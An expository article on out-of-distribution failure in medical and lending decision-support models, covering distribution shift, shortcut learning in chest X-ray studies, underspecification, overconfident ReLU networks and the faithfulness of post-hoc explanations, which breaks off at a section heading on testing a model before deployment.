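# Out-of-distribution failure and the limits of interpretability in high-stakes AI decision support

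## The basic ideas behind decision support, unfamiliar data and explanations

A decision-support system is software that uses information about a case to advise the person who must decide it. Doctors use such systems to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or to help read X-rays. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and child-welfare agencies use them to help choose which reports of neglect to investigate. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which the program derives its own rule from many past cases instead of following rules written by an expert. Such a rule can go badly wrong on cases that differ from the past ones, a problem researchers call out-of-distribution failure. When this happens, the user usually sees no sign of it on the screen. One proposed remedy is interpretability, the attempt to show people the basis of a system's output so that they can catch its mistakes.

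### Three roles for a system that advises

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, repeats a very broad description of the field that includes alerts, reminders, treatment guidelines, standard order sets and diagnostic support. For errors, the kind of advice matters less than whether a person looks at the case when the advice is wrong. There are three roles to distinguish on this basis.

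An alert system runs in the background and interrupts staff when a patient's score passes a set level. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to watch for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), works this way. False alerts distract staff. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert, so nothing prompts staff to question the model.

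A second-opinion system assesses cases when a clinician is examining every one anyway. The FDA's examples include software that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a list of possible diagnoses for the clinician to review and revise. The danger is that the clinician accepts bad advice.

Triage software sorts a queue of cases, and the most autonomous kind also decides some cases by itself. A screening programme might let a model sign off X-rays it scores as clearly normal, or a bank might approve low-risk applicants automatically. No one checks those cases, so an error goes unnoticed until the patient's disease becomes apparent or the borrower defaults.

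### Learning from past cases

Developers train a model on cases with known inputs, x, and recorded answers, y. For a sepsis model, x might be a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and y whether the patient had sepsis. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The trained model estimates P(y|x), the probability of the answer given the inputs. Any feature that predicts y in the training data can influence this estimate, including a shortcut, which is a feature with no stable connection to y in other data.

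Using the estimate for a new patient requires assuming that the patient comes from the training distribution, meaning the population of cases that supplied the training data, including how often each kind of case occurs and how cases are recorded. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, if developers can assume nothing about how the new data differ from the old, performance can be arbitrarily poor and learning from the training set is arguably pointless.

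The model still runs when the assumption fails. It applies the same arithmetic to an X-ray of a disease absent from its training data and returns a score in the usual format. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) warns of this silent failure both in recognising diseases and in outlining organs.

### How new cases differ from old ones

Write P(x, y) for the distribution of cases, inputs and answers together. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution in training and in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

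P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor in a split and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists an aging patient population as one cause. An 85-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk as before, but the hospital now sees more patients of that age. If the training data included few of them, the model's estimates for them may always have been poor, and those estimates are now needed more often.

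In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. A change in P(y|x) does not rule out label shift, because P(y|x) can change when P(y) does. The same cough and fever are more likely to be caused by influenza in January than in July.

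In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(x), does not. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Papers use different names for these shifts. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), and Dolin and colleagues call concept shift "concept drift", so it is safer to go by the formula than the name. A real change can also involve more than one kind of shift. Dolin and colleagues' table of causes lists a new laboratory test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, under covariate shift. But if the new test uses a different scale, a reading of 40 no longer carries the same risk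 as before, so P(y|x) has changed too. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a remedy designed only for covariate shift or only for concept shift cannot deal with such combinations.

The sepsis alerts of 2020 show how hard it can be to tell what kind of shift has occurred. Across 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day and the share of patients who set one off rose from 9% to 21%. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an episode of this kind as a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. The counts are not enough to establish this. Wong and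 colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the patients who remained were sicker.

Distribution shift is a change across a population, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers call these inputs near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how much they differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines a near-OOD image as one showing a class, such as a disease, that the training set left out, and a far-OOD image as one from a different kind of imaging. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) makes the same distinction for patient records. It treats elderly patients as near-OOD for a model trained on younger ones, and patients from a different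 dataset as far-OOD.

The boundaries are conventions. A changed scanner counts as OOD on the definition above, but one study that *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reviews put new imaging devices in a separate class of altered but still in-distribution images, and kept "near" for unseen diseases and "far" for different organs. The distinction between near and far is useful because near cases are harder to detect. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested popular detection methods on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The methods did well on some categories of foreign image but failed on those closest to the training distribution. Any radiographer would notice a photograph of a foot sent to a chest X-ray model, but an unfamiliar lung disease is less obvious.

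### Measuring how good the advice is

The table below uses invented figures. A model sorts 1,000 patients at hospital A and 1,000 at hospital B into four levels of stated risk. The disease is a tenth as common at hospital B.

| Risk stated by the model | Hospital A: patients | Hospital A: ill | Hospital B: patients | Hospital B: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 540 | 1 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 300 | 3 |
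| 20% | 150 | 30 | 135 | 3 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

To turn scores into alerts, someone must choose an operating threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. If hospital A sets it at 15%, the model flags the 200 patients in the two upper groups, of whom 60 are ill. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, is 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity, the share of well patients whom it does not flag, is 760 of 900, or 84%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 60 of 200, or 30%.

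Lowering the threshold to 5% raises the same model's sensitivity to 90%, but it now flags half the hospital's patients, specificity drops to 54%, and only 18% of flagged patients are ill. Choosing between the two settings is a clinical judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

AUROC summarises the ranking without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well patient, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hospital A it is 0.81. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many alerts a nurse will receive or how many will be right.

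Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It is perfect at hospital A, where 30 of the 50 patients with a stated risk of 60% are ill.

Hospital B is a case of pure label shift. Scores among ill patients have the same spread as at Hospital A, as do scores among well patients. Sensitivity is therefore still 60%, specificity 84% and AUROC 0.81, and a report listing those three figures would show no problem with the model. But only six of the 160 patients it flags at the 15% threshold are ill, a positive predictive value of about 4%. Of the patients with a stated risk of 60%, only 12% are ill.

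*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* says that differences in prevalence damage calibration most, and that correcting for them is easy, at least in simple linear models. It adds that the underlying difference between sites is in the prevalence of a disease's causes. If the causes differ, the ill patients at the new site may look different too, and then sensitivity and AUROC cannot be expected to stay the same.

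Measured losses are often smaller than in the invented example, but they still matter to patients. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that one system for reading thyroid ultrasound had a sensitivity of 92% at first and 84% in different hospitals, so it missed sixteen in every hundred positive cases instead of eight. Performance can also decline over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model trained on records from 2008 to 2010. It estimates that, for 100 consecutive intensive-care patients, 11 of them with sepsis, and at a threshold of 10%, the model would miss one more septic patient and raise seven more false alarms in 2017–2019 than its performance in the earlier period would suggest.

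### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a set of three if-then rules that uses age and number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin herself uses the term more loosely, to include models with various constraints on their form, and sees a spectrum from full transparency to light constraint. A black box, by contrast, is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret.

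A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a black-box model has given its output. Widely used methods include LIME and SHAP, which score the inputs by importance, and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the black box, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere, and a user may not know where.

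A second model can reproduce a model's predictions without describing how the original reached them. In Rudin's example, age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions of a rearrest model quite well with the rule that Black defendants are high-risk, even if the original never used race.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They say that for a judge reading an explanation of a defendant's risk score, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also show why testing explanations with users does not reveal whether they are faithful. A system could highlight random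 meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

The example is contrived, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. The problem is acute for language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive explanation can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

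Jacovi and Goldberg partly disagree with Rudin about interpretable models. Rudin holds that such models supply their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs proof. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a language model that give some words more weight than others. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that. The claim of inherent interpretability is hard to dispute for a model made of three written rules, since anyone can work through them by hand, but it becomes doubtful as the model grows and the readable part is only one component among many.

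Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary from one region of inputs to another. This would make it harder to use explanations to expose OOD failures, because a method that tracks the model closely on familiar patients may track it poorly on unfamiliar ones, where explanations are needed most.

### What a person must know before relying on the advice

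US law exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation, provided that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations themselves and need not rely primarily on those recommendations. For such a review, the FDA says clinicians should be told the intended users and patients, the required inputs and their quality, how the developers built the algorithm and on whose data, and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups in which its performance varied or was not tested. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify because clinicians have no time for the review and because time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that should overrule it.

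Although the guidance is not binding and governs only an exemption, it is a reasonable first answer to the question of what someone must know before relying on advice like this. Most of the items on the list describe the model's past. A doctor at hospital B could read them all and still take a score of 60% at face value, because they don't include the share of her own hospital's patients with that score who turn out to be ill. Someone has to measure that. She would also want to know whether her patient resembles the ones in the studies. A warning about unexpected inputs helps with a missing blood test, but a clean, correctly exposed X-ray of a disease that the training set lacked may not trigger one. If the score comes with an explanation, she needs to know whether anyone has tested its faithfulness on patients like hers.

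## Finding out why a model would fail on new data

A developer's documents and training data are often enough to predict how a model will fail at a new site before anyone runs it there, but different causes of failure require different checks. Tabulating the training cases by scanner may reveal a misleading clue in the images, while a difference in how common the disease is shows up only when someone compares figures from the training site and the new site.

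### Shortcuts

Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays of 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 1,000 without it. Staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so 90% of the pneumonia images come from it, compared with 10% of the others. The machine prints a small tag on each image. A model that relies only on the tag classifies 900 patients in each group correctly, an accuracy of 90%, and does equally well on new images from the same hospital. At a hospital that scans everyone on the same kind of portable machine, the model classifies every patient as having pneumonia. If one patient in ten there has it, the model's accuracy is 10%.

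A real model would combine the tag with signs of disease, but it can still fail. Suppose it also detects a cloudy patch in the lung, which 80% of sick patients and 20% of well patients have, whichever machine took the image. In the training data, the tag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 and the patch multiplies them by 4, while the absence of either divides the odds by the same number. A patient with the tag and no patch gets odds of 9 to 4, or a 69% risk. Everyone at the all-portable hospital has the tag, so with an operating threshold of 50% the model still flags everyone. At a hospital with no portable machines, a patient with a patch gets odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% risk, so the model misses every case. AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.80 at both hospitals, because only the patch now separates the sick from the well.

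Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this behaviour in 158,323 real chest X-rays. The images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on images from NIH. One trained at NIH had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai.

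A network trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The separate scores were hardly different from those of the single-site networks. Most of the apparent gain from pooling came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled set. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals.

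To test the explanation directly, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test set | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
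| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was linked to the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test set and the worse it tended to do on the Indiana data. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). Still, all four unbalanced networks did significantly worse on the Indiana data than on the pooled test set, and the balanced one did not.

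A model trained on data from a single hospital can still learn to rely on where an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after going through images by hand.

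The early COVID-19 models were a more extreme case. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negatives from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design by combining 408 positive images, gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on this data did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia data also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Although the Valencia positives and negatives came from one region, they were from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

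DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap. So did models tested only on positives in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the collections' different definitions of a positive case are unlikely to have caused it. X-rays carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 were multiplied by about a million for the negative image and divided by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the marker could decide the model's answer, though one pair of images is not enough to show how often it did.

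DeGrave and colleagues found that shortcuts can still work in external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site that played no part in building it. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both places, a model can pass an external test while making little use of signs of the disease. From several experiments, DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they had no way to measure the share directly.

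The first question for a developer is where the positive and negative cases came from. If the two groups came from different places, the reported accuracy means very little. Otherwise, someone should tabulate the diagnosis against hospital, ward, machine, image format and date, and check how well those fields alone predict it. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help to identify likely confounders.

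Some shortcuts can't be found in the records because they depend on properties nobody writes down, such as how sharp an image is. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers, called detectives, that are each built to respond to one such property. If a detective for sharpness can separate positive from negative images better than chance, sharpness is available as a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the properties tested, so a detective for sharpness would miss a difference in left and right markers.

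### Why training produces shortcuts when a stable feature would do

In the toy hospital the lung patch was an imperfect sign, so using the tag as well improved accuracy. A model might use the tag even if the lungs gave the right answer every time, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. The animal's shape always identifies it, but most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. They proved their results for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the products, and identified two mechanisms.

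The one they call geometric skew comes from hard cases. Given enough time, training tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights that still put every case at least a set distance, the margin, on the correct side of the boundary. Unusual animals need large weights to reach the margin, and larger datasets contain more unusual animals. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on handwritten digits that the necessary weights grow with the number of images. A classifier that uses shape alone needs weights large enough for the hardest case in the dataset. If it also uses the background, which is enough to classify cows on grass and camels on sand, the shape weights have to fit only the few animals on the wrong background. This combination has smaller weights overall, so training tends towards it.

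Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the animals in the wrong place, divided by the size needed for all the animals. If the background counts as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies, in the simplified statement of the theorem,

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When the misplaced animals are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and w cannot be above zero. When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its score by at least 1.2. A cow that was at the margin, with a score of 1, then falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

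Statistical skew comes from the way gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. At the start all cases have about the same error, so the first step follows the average case. If the background matches the animal in a proportion p of photographs, the push on the background's weight is proportional to 2p − 1. That is zero when p is 0.5, but at p = 0.9 it is 80% of the push on a shape feature of the same scale. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the background's contribution relative to the shape's fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and starts from a higher level for larger p. Halving it requires squaring the training time, say from a thousand steps to a million, and in practice the developer stops long before that.

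One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks by using two datasets. The first contained two copies of each training image, one with an added clue that matched the label and one with a clue that contradicted it. The second repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact duplicates add no new hard cases, so the geometry was unchanged, but the networks trained on the second dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the clue.

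A common repair is to repeat the rare combinations or give them extra weight. This corrects the imbalance on average but, by the same reasoning about duplicates, leaves the geometric skew in place. Adding new and varied examples of the rare combinations can reduce both the imbalance and the skew. Discarding some examples of the common combinations can too, but it shrinks the training set. A buyer should ask how many different patients the developer had in the small cells of the table, such as sick patients scanned on the fixed machine and well patients scanned on the portable one.

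Tabulation can also miss causes of failure. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues gave most photographs of cats and dogs a blue tint and a few a green one, with no relation between tint and animal. Testing on green photographs alone still lowered a network's accuracy by at least 20%. They trace this to a correlation, which no human would see, between the label and the difference between two colour channels. They also say that complicated tasks and deep networks will bring other failure mechanisms, and they leave open whether one remedy could work for all of them.

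### Models that are equal on the test set and different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained in the same way on the same cases often fail differently on new data. Shortcuts in the data therefore can't fully explain these failures. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights.

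In a standard epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this growth rate. If it is 0.1, then β could be 0.3 with D at 5 days, or 0.15 with D at 20 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%. Fitting the same data more carefully cannot show which version is right, so epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

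D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained it ten times, changing only the random starting point of the last training stage, and tested all ten networks on a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new-camera images (287 against 3,712) does not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital using the new camera could have received either network with the same test report.

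The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a network for skin conditions differed in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types. The variation looked systematic only for type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their genetic example is stronger. They built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure from DNA, all about equally good for British participants in a large study. A version's performance for British participants barely predicted its performance for the other participants (rank correlation of 0.135).

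Underspecification can also determine how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. In 100 versions of a language model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The useful evidence for a buyer is how models from several training runs perform on data unlike the training set, and how much their results vary. Test reports that describe only the best run are rarely useful for this. The buyer also needs to confirm that the model on offer is the one that was tested. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers tend to publish instructions for making their models instead of the trained models, and that one set of instructions can produce a range of models. A retrained version of an approved product therefore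 needs new tests, even if the developer changed nothing else.

### A change in how common the disease is

A model with no shortcuts and no hidden variation can still mislead if the disease is rarer at the new site, as it was at the invented hospital B. If 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If only 2% are ill, it flags 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, and the value falls to 15.5%.

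Odds make the calculation quicker. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. Stated risks can be corrected in a similar way, by multiplying the model's odds by the odds of disease at the new site and dividing by the odds of disease in the training data. In this example, a stated risk of 50% becomes 15.5%. The correction is valid only for pure label shift.

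In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set thresholds to catch 95% of cases at each hospital. The network trained at NIH then had a slightly lower specificity at Mount Sinai (21%) than at NIH (25%). But its positive predictive value was 40.1% at Mount Sinai and only 1.5% at NIH, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A brochure could have quoted the 40.1% accurately, but the figure would not have been useful to a hospital with few pneumonia patients.

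To check this, the buyer only needs to compare the proportion of positive cases in the data behind the reported figures with the proportion among the local patients the model will be used on. Developers often enrich their test sets with positive cases to get enough of them, so the proportion in the test data can be far higher than in any clinic.

### Changes in recording and treatment

Before applying that correction, researchers should check what each site counted as a positive case. Part of the large difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the other sites arose because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sites used. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker too, since most of its images came from portable machines on the wards, while all of Indiana's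 came from outpatients. Without a common definition, nobody can tell how much of Mount Sinai's 34.2% rate was due to the looser rule.

Inputs can also contain traces of treatment. Zech and colleagues cite pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the positive X-rays in the NIH data show the tube, so a network can learn to detect tubes. In an emergency department, it would then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network could still pass external validation at many of them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar problem with skin lesions, where a network relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they already thought suspicious.

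Reviewers can detect this kind of failure from documents that record when each input became available. They can check whether each input would exist when the model is supposed to give its advice, and whether it would exist if nobody had yet suspected the disease. Documents can also help them detect failures caused by changes in codes, forms and units. For example, a new billing rule can change what a diagnosis code means without any change in the patients.

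Using a model can also change the data. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of blood results deteriorate. A hospital installs a model that correctly gives them a 40% risk, and doctors respond to its alerts with early treatment that prevents half of the deteriorations. The records now show a rate of 20%, so anyone checking calibration will conclude that the model overstates the risk. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will give these patients a 20% risk, and with an alert threshold of 30% it will stop raising alerts for them. Doctors will then no longer treat them early, and the rate will return to 40%.

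Lenders have a different version of this problem. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a model that wrongly rejects a whole group of people also prevents the bank from collecting the evidence that could correct it. In either setting, a developer who retrains on data from after the launch should be able to say which cases the model influenced, what staff did in response, and how the retraining accounts for that influence. Storing the model's output and the action taken with each case makes this possible, but few people think to do it until they need the data.

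### Why networks stay confident far from their data

These failures would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell on unfamiliar cases. In many networks it rises instead, partly for mathematical reasons. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved the main result in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. A ReLU network is built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Within any region of inputs where no unit switches between these two states, the network's output is a straight-line function of its input. There are finitely many such regions, so multiplying a typical input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves.

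From there on, the score for each possible answer rises or falls along a straight line, and the answer whose line has the greatest slope leads the others by an ever-growing margin. The network's last step, called softmax, turns the gaps between scores into probabilities, so the leading answer's probability approaches 100% as the gaps grow. The only exceptions are special cases, such as two answers with exactly parallel lines. The calculation is the same whether or not the training data contained anything similar.

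With a single input and two possible answers, the network behaves like logistic regression once the input is in the last region. Suppose a model estimates the risk of kidney failure from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and that for high values the log-odds are 2c − 3, where c is the level in milligrams per decilitre. A level of 1.0 gives a risk of 27%, and a level of 3.0 gives 95%. If a new laboratory reports in micromoles per litre, the normal value of 1.0 arrives as 88. The log-odds are then 173, and the model displays a risk of 100% for a healthy patient.

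The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as laboratory values entered in the wrong unit. X-ray pixels have a maximum brightness, so an X-ray cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not establish that a network will be confident about a lung disease it has not seen. It does remove any reason to assume that confidence will fall on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also proposed training networks to be unsure about noise, which reduced the problem in their tests, but the theorem still applies to ReLU networks trained this way.

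A buyer can check the range of every input in the training data and ask what the software does with a value outside it. Rejecting the value or limiting it to the known range takes little effort and prevents the creatinine error. Images have no equally simple range to check.

### What more data and larger models change

Collecting more data or training a bigger network cannot fix some of these causes, although developers often respond to poor results at a new site this way. The correct positive predictive value for a clinic depends on how common the disease is there, which cannot be determined from even a million extra cases from elsewhere. Training on more data recorded under an old practice fits the model more closely to that practice, and training on more data from after the launch can strengthen a feedback loop. The theorem about confidence holds for ReLU networks of every size, although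 broader training data reduce the number of real cases that are far from the training data.

The kind of training data affects shortcut learning more than the amount does. If every positive case in a dataset comes from one source, doubling the dataset with more of the same data leaves the source just as predictive. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that additional data do not necessarily help against shortcuts and recommends checking datasets for bias before building a model. More varied data may help even when they also introduce a new shortcut. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained on data from both hospitals had a greatly inflated score on the pooled test set, but it also had the highest AUROC in Indiana, at 0.815 compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-site networks. With only 39 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

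Changing the size of the model made little difference to the COVID-19 shortcuts. Janizek told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect, whereas better data had a "very sizable impact". Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, give a more detailed reason to doubt that models fail because they lack capacity. They trained networks to find prostate cancer in either ordinary photographs of stained slides or infrared images of the same tissue, which record chemical composition in ten bands. The infrared networks had a test accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for the networks trained on photographs.

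The infrared images contained enough information for higher accuracy. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained slides and trained on those, accuracy rose to 83.2%. The infrared networks had relied on a simple clue, the overall chemical signature, and took almost nothing useful from the structure of the tissue. Averaging each infrared image into a single spectrum, which removes all spatial detail, lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while the same treatment lowered the stained-slide networks' accuracy by more than 20 points. Many of the infrared networks' layers were largely redundant, and removing connections or resetting whole layers did less damage than in the other networks. A larger network would have had even more unused capacity. Current methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem either. The study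 is a counterexample to the idea that capacity is the bottleneck, but it covers only one organ and one unusual type of image, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with ordinary X-rays.

Among the causes of failure, scale has helped most clearly with underspecification, but only in part. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard network for everyday photographs with a much larger one first trained on some 300 million images. On photographs with badly reduced contrast, average accuracy was 9% for the standard network and 46% for the large one. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies of the standard network disagreed on 51% of the images, and two copies of the large one disagreed on 25%. But accuracy on the low-contrast images varied more between copies of the large network, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared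 with 0.8 for the standard network. On the ordinary test set, the standard deviation was about 0.1 for both. A buyer of the larger model could expect better performance on unfamiliar images, but would still need to test the particular copy delivered.

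## Testing a predictive model before a new site uses it

Documents and training data can show how a model is likely to fail at a new hospital, but measuring how often it fails requires running it on that hospital's patients. The usual procedure is to write down what the model is for, test it on past cases, run it on current ones without showing clinicians its output, adjust it, and check how well it works for particular groups of patients before deciding whether to use it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example to follow through these steps because independent researchers have tested two versions of it at many American hospitals.

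### Stating the intended use

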